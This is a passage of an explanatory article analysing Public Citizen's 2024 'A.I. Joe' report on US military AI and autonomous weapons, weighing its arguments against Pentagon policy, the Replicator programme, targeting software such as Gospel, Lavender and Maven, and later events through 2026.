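# "A.I. Joe": Public Citizen's 2024 report on military AI and autonomous weapons

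## What is the "A.I. Joe" report, and what was it responding to?

*A.I. Joe* (2024), by Robert Weissman and Savannah Wooten, is a 19-page report on the US military's use of artificial intelligence. Public Citizen, an American non-profit that lobbies and goes to court on behalf of consumers, published it on 28 February 2024. Weissman was then the group's president, and Wooten was its advocate for People Over Pentagon, a campaign against high military spending. The title plays on G.I. Joe, the American toy soldier.

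Weissman and Wooten think the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) is adopting AI too quickly. They worry most about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots". Weissman and Wooten still expect the Pentagon to use more AI, write that it should, and accept that many uses will be harmless or even save lives.

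"A.I. Joe" contains no new data and draws on Pentagon policies and speeches, newspaper reporting and research by campaign groups, some of them Public Citizen's allies. Public Citizen belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, whose analysis the report relies on, co-founded that coalition. Anyone who wants to verify a claim in the report has to check the original source.

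The report starts with Pentagon policy and moves on to autonomous weapons, nuclear launch, software that proposes targets, and deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio). It then turns to the companies that sell military AI, and ends with four recommendations:

1. The United States should pledge not to deploy autonomous weapons and should support a treaty that prohibits some of them and regulates the rest.
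2. Congress should write into law the existing policy that only humans can launch nuclear weapons.
3. The United States should pledge not to use deepfakes in battle or to influence foreign affairs, and should negotiate a global ban.
4. The Pentagon should pay for AI out of the budget it already has.

The wording of the recommendations is not quite consistent. In their summary, Weissman and Wooten want a pledge not to "develop or deploy" autonomous weapons, but the full recommendation covers only use and deployment, which would leave the Pentagon free to build and test them. The heading of the fourth recommendation rules out any increase in AI spending, but the text below it rules out only an increase in the total budget.

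### The Pentagon's own rules

Much of the report responds to the Pentagon's own rules for AI. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which the Department of Defense restated in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Staff must use judgment and remain responsible for the AI they deploy ("responsible"), take deliberate steps against unintended bias ("equitable"), and understand how a system works well enough to audit it ("traceable"). Each system needs a well-defined use and testing throughout its life ("reliable"), and operators must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways ("governable"). Weissman and Wooten call this policy very limited. They argue that it establishes who is responsible for a decision to use AI but leaves the Pentagon free to approve uses they consider irresponsible in themselves.

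Directive 3000.09, which deals specifically with weapons, dates from 2012, and the version Weissman and Wooten discuss took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require a person to approve each attack. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the targets. A missile is semi-autonomous if an operator chooses a particular formation of tanks and the missile finds its own way there, but autonomous if the operator specifies only a model of tank and the missile searches for examples.

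An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will break off or consult its operator if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the military puts the weapon into use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the three reviewers look at test results, training and a full legal review. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming objects and not at people.

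Weissman and Wooten take most of their criticism of the directive from a review that Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The reviewers accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but still found the directive inadequate.

One concerns the waiver, which lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Weissman and Wooten add that the Pentagon declines to report whether it has granted any waivers. Human Rights Watch, however, recorded that an official at a January 2023 briefing would not say whether any weapon had gone through the review at all. In 2019 a spokesperson had told a trade publication that no weapon had yet been required to. As Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived it.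 Congress has since taken up the point in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which has a section headed "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". AGORA's entry for *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists the section as enacted.

The reviewers also objected to the deletion of the word "control". The 2012 text referred to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 text mentions only "failures". A Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that the change was for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how "control" differed from "judgment". The Department of Defense still requires protection against tampering and against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", so Weissman and Wooten go too far in leaving the impression that the Pentagon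 stopped worrying about hijacked weapons. The deletion probably matters more for diplomacy, because most governments that want a treaty want it to guarantee human control, and American delegates have repeatedly objected to the word.

"A.I. Joe" also criticizes the directive for covering only the Defense Department. The directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations, or the border agencies. Weissman and Wooten concede that a departmental directive is inherently limited in this way. Only Congress or the president could close the gap.

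Weissman and Wooten have a more basic objection. They write that the directive's biggest shortcoming is that it permits lethal autonomous weapons "at all". They are right that it does. Reviewers can turn down a given weapon, but the directive bans no category, and under its definition, minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging ...". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive set out "a very responsible approach". He is not really arguing about the same thing as Weissman and Wooten. Even a review that worked perfectly, with no waivers and full publicity, would approve some autonomous weapons, and they reject that outcome on moral grounds.

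The rules Public Citizen criticised may not last long. Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. DefenseScoop reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requiring it to review the policy every year.

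### Replicator and what followed it

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who signed the revised directive, announced a programme called Replicator seven months later, on 28 August 2023. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable", Pentagon jargon for cheap enough that the military accepts losing many of them. Hicks wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops without risking American lives.

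Weissman and Wooten admit to "more than a little uncertainty" about what Replicator would be. They infer that the Pentagon meant to send so many cheap drones at China that some would get past its air defences. They also infer that such a swarm would probably rely on autonomous weapons, since people cannot closely supervise that many machines. This was no more than a reasonable guess. When the Associated Press asked whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, a spokesperson refused to answer.

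The Pentagon planned to spend roughly $1 billion on Replicator over two years and kept some of the planned purchases secret. One purchase it announced, in May 2024, was the Switchblade 600, a small one-way attack drone. An operator steers it onto its target, so not every Replicator system was an autonomous weapon in the report's sense. No public count shows that thousands of systems had arrived by the August 2025 deadline. At a panel that Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, held for the programme's second anniversary, one speaker praised the Biden administration for starting it and the Trump administration for continuing with similar technology.

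By then the Pentagon was moving the work to new offices. In 2025 it set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* describes as essentially Replicator's successor. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare would follow, meaning a headquarters under one of the existing top-level commands. In July a single manager took charge of all the department's unmanned programmes, including the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology (Seapower, 2026).

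Then, on 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a larger organization, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would have powers like those of a military service and spread autonomous and robotic systems through the whole force. His reason was that technology is moving faster than the Pentagon can buy it, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. The command does not exist yet. Creating it takes an act of Congress, though its planners have written that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. The planners describe the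 mission as building cheap unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost.

### The argument about money

Public Citizen has long campaigned against corporate influence in Washington, and the last third of the report reflects that focus. Weissman and Wooten argue that a new group of AI companies wants a share of the Pentagon's money and has learned from the old contractors how to get it.

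According to "A.I. Joe", the companies' favourite argument is competition with China. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense who advises the military AI company Shield AI, has written that China is working hard to overtake the United States in AI, above all for military purposes. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House committee in July 2023 that the United States risked "doing too little too late". Weissman and Wooten call this "playing the China card". They show that the people making the argument stand to gain from it, but that doesn't make the argument wrong, and they do not examine whether China is ahead.

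The companies also complain about how the Pentagon buys things. After proving that a product works, a young firm may wait years with little income before it wins a large contract, a period the industry calls the "valley of death". The Pentagon pays established contractors to develop weapons over many years, while start-ups spend their investors' money. Weissman and Wooten answer that many of these firms have nothing ready to sell and really want more Pentagon funding. Both claims can be true. If the Pentagon wants suppliers other than the old contractors, somebody has to pay for the years before production, and the companies can fairly say that the Pentagon already does this for their larger rivals. That argument supports funding new firms, but it does not by itself settle whether the money should be added to the existing budget or taken from older programmes.

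"A.I. Joe" cites company boards and advisers as evidence of influence. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, sits on the board of C3.ai. Drone maker Anduril's advisers include a retired Air Force general and a retired admiral, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, has a former acting deputy secretary of defense. These connections show access, but Weissman and Wooten do not link any of these people to a particular contract.

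The report's case against Eric Schmidt is more specific. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which called in 2021 for massive public investment in AI. He was also an early and major investor in Rebellion Defense, a military AI company. Weissman and Wooten cite a Bloomberg report that Schmidt told a Capitol Hill audience in June 2023 that people who go from the commission into government "are your emissaries", and compared this to placing your own person inside a company so that it will buy from you. They do not have to infer how this influence works, because Schmidt described it himself. They also repeat a count of at least 57 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and a fund he founded, but that count comes from a conservative campaign group and covers AI companies in general, so it is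 weak evidence of military business.

Weissman and Wooten recommend that the Pentagon pay for AI from its existing budget. They argue that AI ought to save money because it lets people do more with less. They also point out that the Pentagon had a projected budget of $886 billion, could not pass an audit, and had itself identified more than $100 billion in bureaucratic waste. The argument about savings is weak. Software may well make paperwork cheaper, but Replicator was a plan to buy thousands of machines that the military did not already own, and that gives no reason to expect savings. The point about waste is stronger, although it would apply just as well to any other new programme.

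Hicks said that Replicator would need no new money. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House subcommittee on military technology, soon worried that it would take money from other programmes, and by December 2023 technology executives were complaining to Hicks that it had no funding. When the report came out, the Pentagon had just asked for $300 million for a first batch of drones, according to Public Citizen's press release, *AI Warfighting Is Dangerous, Lethal, Costly Without Protections*. Weissman and Wooten predicted that billions more would follow in new budget lines.

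The Pentagon's latest request is much larger. For fiscal 2027 it wants $58.5 billion for AI and a project to link the sensors and forces of all the services, and about $54 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", according to budget documents reviewed by DefenseScoop. (The two figures may overlap, so they can't safely be added.) The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had previously received about $226 million, according to *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026), so $54 billion would be roughly 240 times as much. Of that sum, $39.2 billion is "mandatory" funding, which would come from outside the annual spending bills. This is still a request, and some of the money would buy drones that a person flies by remote control. But it is the opposite of what Weissman and Wooten recommended, and the $54 billion alone equals about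 6 per cent of the whole budget that they already thought too large.

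## Why does the report say machines must not decide to kill?

Weissman and Wooten concede that autonomous weapons keep American troops out of danger and can act on new intelligence almost at once. In theory, the weapons also cost less than conventional ones, and their more precise aim may spare bystanders. But Weissman and Wooten think the drawbacks "vastly" outweigh these benefits, because it is immoral to let a machine decide to kill and because the weapons will go wrong in dangerous ways.

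"A.I. Joe" makes a moral objection to machines deciding to kill and also predicts accidents, and these reasons need different kinds of support. The moral objection would still fully apply to a weapon that never misidentified a target, but most of the predictions about accidents would not. The report mixes the two, sometimes within a paragraph.

### The moral objection

The report's "most serious worry" is that autonomous weapons "inherently dehumanize the people targeted" and make widespread killing easier to tolerate. An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a stored description, called a target profile, and attacks if they match. Even if the match is correct, nobody has considered whether that particular person should die. Weissman and Wooten quote the International Committee of the Red Cross, which objects to replacing human decisions about life and death "with sensor, software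 and machine processes".

Weissman and Wooten assert this premise more than they argue for it, so "A.I. Joe" offers little to persuade a reader who doesn't already share it. Many people do hold it as a starting point, and not only on the left. In *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner, Camosy (2026) objected that putting lives at the mercy of robots goes against the principles of "our civilization".

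Thomas Hammes, a former Marine officer at the US National Defense University, writes in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* that he cannot see how death by autonomous weapon has less dignity than death at human hands, when fatigue, anger or prejudice so often moves the person pulling the trigger. People also design, program, position and activate every such weapon. Weissman and Wooten could reply that there is a real difference, even if it doesn't matter to the person who dies. A soldier who kills in anger has failed to use the judgment everyone expects of soldiers, whereas a machine never uses judgment at all.

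Jeremy Moses, who studies the ethics of war at the University of Canterbury, raised another objection in Salon's *Experts alarmed over AI in military as Gaza turns into “testing ground”*. He thinks autonomous weapons are "no more dehumanizing" than bayonets or guided missiles, because people dehumanize the enemy well before anyone deploys a weapon. He argues that decision-makers are always responsible for mass killing, and that arguing about the technology distracts from them. They can choose not to deploy AI systems if they fear what the systems might do.

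Moses is probably right about the word "inherently". A mine that releases a torpedo at a submarine doesn't seem to dehumanize the crew any more than a torpedo fired by a sailor does. His last point supports Weissman and Wooten's case, since the pledge they want would be such a choice by decision-makers. They could add that autonomous weapons may let existing contempt cause more deaths, because people would no longer have to act on it themselves.

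In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz open their discussion of autonomous weapons and systematic killing with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt immense guilt over his minor role in the Hiroshima bombing. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote to Eatherly to warn that technology lets people take part in such acts "unknowingly and indirectly". Eatherly's case suggests that even someone with a distant part in killing can feel guilty about it, though his guilt came too late to save anyone.

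### Would autonomy spare civilians?

Weissman and Wooten also predict that autonomous weapons would raise the civilian death toll. They write that US drone strikes in the "war on terror" killed at least hundreds of civilians because of bad intelligence and circumstance, even though the drones worked properly. Autonomous weapons would rely on the same intelligence, and people would still gather and move unpredictably, so autonomy would not lower the toll. They expect more deaths because force would be easier to authorize when the decision looks purely technical and the victims feel morally distant, and because no human would be left to look at the scene and hold back.

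Weissman and Wooten give no source for the number of deaths or for their cause, but the number is plausible. The Obama administration counted 64 to 116 civilian deaths from strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015, and independent groups counted several hundred. Weissman and Wooten's explanation also fits the best-known case. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white car for about eight hours, mistook its driver for an Islamic State bomber and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The missile hit its intended target, but the common sense of the people watching did not stop the strike.

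The evidence also doesn't fully support the prediction. A more accurate weapon still destroys the wrong house if an analyst picks the wrong one. But if a family walks into the yard after the order to fire, a weapon that monitors the target until the last second might abort the strike. Autonomy could therefore prevent some of the deaths that Weissman and Wooten attribute to circumstance, even if it did nothing about mistaken identity.

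The strongest published case for autonomy compares machines with actual soldiers, not perfect ones. In Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots do not feel the fear and anger that can cloud a soldier's judgment. A robot also has no life to protect, so its designers could make it hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Robert Work, vice-chairman of Schmidt's AI commission, said that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than humans and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", according to Hot Air's *U.S. has "moral imperative" to develop AI weapons, says panel* (2021).

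Work's claim was still a hypothesis, and Arkin agreed in 2009 that robots were not ready for the battlefield. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) opposes a ban without claiming that using the weapons is right all things considered. Weissman and Wooten could let Work test his hypothesis, because their full recommendation leaves room for research and trials. They could reply to Arkin that a machine without anger also lacks mercy, so replacing soldiers removes both the soldier who would commit a massacre and the one who would refuse to shoot. They offer no evidence about which is more common.

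The point about distance is weaker than it looks. Jessica Wolfendale, a philosopher at Case Western Reserve University, told Salon that militaries can already kill people thousands of miles away at no risk to themselves. Autonomy would only add to that distance. She supports the point about apparent objectivity, since people tend to credit technology with moral values it does not have. The evidence for that comes mostly from AI target generation, where a person still approves each attack.

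### Who answers for a mistake?

Wolfendale also raises a problem that Weissman and Wooten barely discuss. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a legitimate target, the killing could be a war crime. But when the machine makes part of the decision, it is harder to say that the humans at the top are solely responsible. She calls this an "accountability gap", in which nobody may be held accountable for the death.

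Hammes sees no accountability gap, because investigators would look, as they do now, at the person who fired the weapon and the commander who gave the order. That works if the commander was reckless, but it works less well if the weapon passed its tests, the commander followed the training and the software then failed in a way nobody foresaw, because the officer responsible would perhaps not be guilty of anything. Human Rights Watch likewise argues that the weapons' opacity and unpredictability would make it hard to hold operators or developers accountable. The problem is not new, since conventional weapons also malfunction. How much worse autonomy makes it depends on how often autonomous weapons fail unexpectedly.

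### Hammes's argument from Ukraine

Weissman and Wooten quote Hammes's conclusion and then move on without discussing it, though they agree with him more than they acknowledge. Hammes writes that refusing autonomous weapons was "both reasonable and ethical" during the American drone hunts, when analysts had days or weeks to study a target and senior officers usually consulted lawyers. He would still refuse them in those conditions. The report's main evidence about civilian deaths comes from drone strikes in this kind of conflict, where Hammes agrees with the report's conclusion.

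Hammes's own case is about war on the scale of Ukraine. Both sides there fly hundreds of drones at a time and jam the radio links between drones and pilots. An autonomous drone needs no link, and an army can launch more of them than it has pilots. Ukraine ordered 200,000 drones for 2023 and had trained 10,000 pilots. Hammes finds it hard to imagine anything less ethical than sending citizens to war without the weapons to win. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, sees the same pressures and is afraid that they will remove humans from targeting decisions completely.

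Hammes adds that autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Since 1979 the United States has had the Captor mine, which sits on the seabed and launches a torpedo when its sensors confirm a target. More than ten countries operate the Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies to a chosen area and searches for a class of targets by their electromagnetic signals.

Weissman and Wooten could answer that these weapons look for submarines and radars, which civilians rarely own, so their record is little evidence of how well a weapon could pick out fighters in a town. Hammes's other example, the anti-personnel mine, attacks whoever steps on it, and most countries have renounced it. The argument from survival is harder to answer. It would excuse almost any weapon that helps a country win, and Russia can use it as easily as Ukraine, but these objections offer no alternative to a Ukrainian commander whose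 drones keep losing contact with their operators.

### How reliable are the weapons?

Weissman and Wooten do not trust testing to prevent errors, because no test can reproduce a real battlefield. They also worry about racial bias, which researchers have repeatedly found in facial recognition, and point out that American targets are often people of color. Such bias matters much more for a weapon that targets people than for one that targets tanks. An essay published on The Republic of Agora (2025), motivated by concern about military rivals such as China, gives some support to their doubts about testing. It finds that the Pentagon does not appear to be developing the tools it needs to systematically assess the accuracy of military AI, let alone predict it.

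"A.I. Joe" also claims that AI cannot use common sense or reason from experience about new situations. Its example, taken from a blog post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, is a driverless Cruise car that got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco. The report could have used a worse case from October 2023, when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of another Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits.

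Later evidence weakens these arguments. Researchers at Waymo, Cruise's main rival, reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. General-purpose AI models have also solved research problems that people had failed to solve, so it is no longer true that AI cannot reason about anything new.

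This does not make a weapon reliable. Waymo chooses and maps the cities where its cars drive, and no enemy there jams signals or disguises vehicles. A cheap drone also has to run its software on a small onboard computer, which cannot hold the largest models.

Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary* (2023) reported that, at the end of 2023, nobody had verified a case of a weapon choosing and attacking its own targets in the wars that campaigners were monitoring. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine considers them the first documented civilian deaths from a drone with autonomous AI targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer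 in the wreckage. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reported that the object-recognition code on it was unencrypted.

It is less clear that the software chose badly. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone was trying to reach the petrol station when it hit a wall, and the debris killed the three civilians. The drone may therefore have picked the target its makers intended. The account also comes from one side in the war, and a single crash is not enough to estimate an error rate.

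Anduril's Altius drones, which Weissman and Wooten list as a system of concern, have a mixed record:

- Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 after they lost communications and missed targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril says its drones hit many Russian targets.
- Two crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025, Reuters reported.
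- Taiwan's army recorded a 100 per cent hit rate when it first fired them at targets at sea in June 2026, according to ETtoday's *陸軍天馬操演Altius-600M無人機首度對海打擊 命中率100％* (2026).

An exercise is an easier test than a front line full of jammers. None of these results measures how well an Altius chooses targets by itself. Hammes could also cite the lost communications as a reason for more autonomy.

### Swarms

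Weissman and Wooten think that drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another, make all of these risks worse. People can't closely supervise so many drones, and the drones' reactions to each other could produce behaviour that nobody foresaw or can follow as it happens. For this they cite PAX, a Dutch peace organization that has worked with Stop Killer Robots on research such as Kayser (2022), *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*. Weissman and Wooten see the problem of supervision as a reason to reject swarms. Hammes agrees that the problem exists but accepts autonomy, which he calls "the only way" to use thousands of drones at once.

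In May 2025, more than a dozen unmanned boats running Anduril's Lattice software shut down after failing to follow instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. This was a safe way to fail, but it stopped all of them at once. Waymo had a comparable problem that December, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Its cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and some cars sat in the road waiting for a reply. Both incidents support the worry about supervising many machines at once. Neither involved machines coordinating in unforeseen ways, so that part of the warning remains a prediction.

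### The list of weapons

Weissman and Wooten cite more than two dozen "weapons systems of concern" as evidence that companies are already developing autonomous weapons. The list comes from Automated Decision Research, which they call a "research nonprofit". Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* describes it as the coalition's own monitoring and research team. Public Citizen is therefore relying on a campaign it belongs to, and the report should have said so there. Weissman and Wooten also leave out the researchers' caveat that some of the 25 systems then on the list were not considered autonomous weapons, although they do mention uncertainty about the Altius.

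*A.I. Joe* gets one of its three American examples wrong. It labels the Sea Hunter a "USV", or unmanned surface vessel, but then says it can reportedly travel thousands of miles "underwater". The Sea Hunter is a three-hulled ship. DARPA (2016), the Pentagon research agency that developed it, described it as able to cross thousands of kilometres "over the open seas", and the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) also classes it as a surface vessel. The mistake may have arisen because the ship's job is to track submarines, or because DARPA at first expected companies to propose partly submerged designs, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Systems Robot Ship Moves Through System Tests* reports. Salon and Common Dreams then wrote that contractors were developing unmanned "submarines".

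The Sea Hunter sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego by itself in 2026, according to Ocean News' *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC* (2026). But Dillow's *Inside the Navy’s New Autonomous Sub-Hunting Warship* (2016) reported at its launch that the prototype was unarmed, and the Navy uses it to carry sensors and run experiments. An unarmed ship is not an autonomous weapon, even if it steers itself, so the Sea Hunter should not have been on a list meant to show that such weapons were coming.

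## How could military AI escalate a war?

A war escalates when it becomes more violent, or when more countries or more destructive weapons enter it. *A.I. Joe* warns of four ways AI might contribute to this: an arms race, software that finds more targets, deepfakes that carry false orders, and a nuclear launch without a human decision.

### An arms race

In a brief discussion of arms races, Weissman and Wooten write that deploying autonomous weapons is "nearly certain" to create one, because that is how military strategy works. They expect contractors to speed up the race, and they think it would push armies to deploy weapons before testing them properly.

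The prediction has held up fairly well. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, cites an estimate that the world's militaries spent $4.6 billion on AI in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, and a forecast that they will spend $38.8 billion in 2028. The $58.5 billion in the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request already exceeds that global forecast, though it covers more than AI.

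In an arms race, each side buys weapons because the other does, so fast spending alone does not prove that there is one. The United States does seem to be reacting to China. Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's larger forces, and competition with China is still the main political argument for autonomous weapons, according to *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026) by FCNL, a Quaker lobby that has joined Stop Killer Robots. Weissman and Wooten treat talk of China as a sales pitch, yet their prediction assumes that the United States and China react to each other. If the two countries do, an American pledge might not stop the race by itself, and the case for a treaty becomes stronger.

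Weissman and Wooten barely explain how an arms race would lead to war. One possible answer comes from a war game that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players acted out a future crisis in which China faced the United States and its allies, and both sides had autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because this was a single game, it shows that such escalation can happen, but not how often it would.

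Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, found the opposite in his own war games, where players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing an aircraft with its crew. Similarly, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But people flew the drones in Lin-Greenberg's games by remote control, so he tested the effect of removing the crew, whereas the RAND game tested autonomous weapons. And if losing a drone matters little to a government, it may send drones to places where it would never risk a pilot.

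The best argument for building these weapons is that they might prevent a war. The Harvard group writes that the weapons make threats more credible because a country can project power cheaply without mobilizing a large force. If China's leaders expected thousands of drones to sink an invasion fleet, they might never send one. Weissman and Wooten describe Replicator's purpose but do not ask whether it could deter a war. That is hard to know, because a war that deterrence prevented leaves little evidence. The Belfer Center group also warns that autonomous weapons create new opportunities for unintended escalation. Deterrence requires that leaders can hold fire when the other side backs down, and they can't do that if their weapons act before they can intervene.

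### Software that proposes targets

The second danger is AI target generation, in which software analyses intelligence and proposes people or places to attack. Weissman and Wooten's example is the Gospel, a system that Israel has used in Gaza. They rely on reporting by +972, Local Call and The Guardian, based on interviews with current and former Israeli intelligence officials. The officials said the Gospel proposed far more targets than the military could find before. According to the reports, this broadened the bombing, and the military hit more homes and civilian buildings. One former official said a person looks at each target but "need not spend a lot of time on them".

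Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new machine produced 100 in a day.

More targets can mean more deaths even if every strike becomes more careful.

*Illustration with invented numbers:*

| | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
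| With the software | 300 | 0.2 | 60 |

Each strike kills half as many civilians, but total civilian deaths rise by half. With these numbers, the software would save lives only if the army carried out fewer than 200 strikes.

The Harvard group describes the Gospel as a tool for "high-precision targeting" and mentions systems that detect civilians and pause an attack. It could be right about both, and total destruction could still rise if AI leads to more strikes. Evidence that AI makes each strike more precise therefore does not refute Weissman and Wooten. However, extra strikes might shorten a war or replace cruder bombing, and the army decides how many of the software's proposals to accept. Israel chose to bomb Gaza much more heavily after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the reporting cannot show how much of the destruction would have happened without the Gospel.

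In April 2024, after *A.I. Joe* came out, +972 reported on another Israeli system, Lavender, which proposes people as targets, whereas the Gospel mostly proposes buildings. +972's sources said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If those numbers are right, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to check targets independently.

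The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs for the Pentagon. According to Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, so Maven may well be better now.

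### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counted at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, and some American reports give 175. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

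AI did play a part in the wider campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify its most important targets and help choose the weapons. Maven includes Anthropic's language model, Claude (Defense One, 2026). Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. These reports don't show that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target.

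The error investigators have found is much older. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but it went unseen because the military's systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. In March, a preliminary Pentagon investigation had already found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated data. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also called an intelligence error the probable cause.

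People disagree about how much AI is to blame for the Iran school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed humans. An article in Lawfare argues that the real problem is how the Pentagon conducts its strikes, whether or not it used AI. FCNL cites early reporting that "overreliance" on AI may be partly to blame. These accounts can be reconciled. People left a wrong record in the database, and a list of 1,000 targets in a day may have given others too little time to notice, though the effect of the list is still a guess. AI could even have helped find the error, since it is good at searching scattered databases for a forgotten note.

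The Pentagon planned to hold back its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). On 10 November, a week after the vote, FCNL described the investigation as ongoing.

Even a full report might not show what role AI played in a strike. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later sent his family a letter of condolence. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, but according to Airwars, the military now says it cannot tell whether particular strikes relied on AI. If the Pentagon does not know which strikes used AI, it can't find out whether AI makes strikes safer or how many extra strikes it leads to.

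A mistaken strike can also draw in another country. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners put the wrong building on the target list. The strike caused a serious crisis with a nuclear power. AI was not involved, but an army that attacks more targets, with less time to check each one, has more chances to make such a mistake.

### False orders

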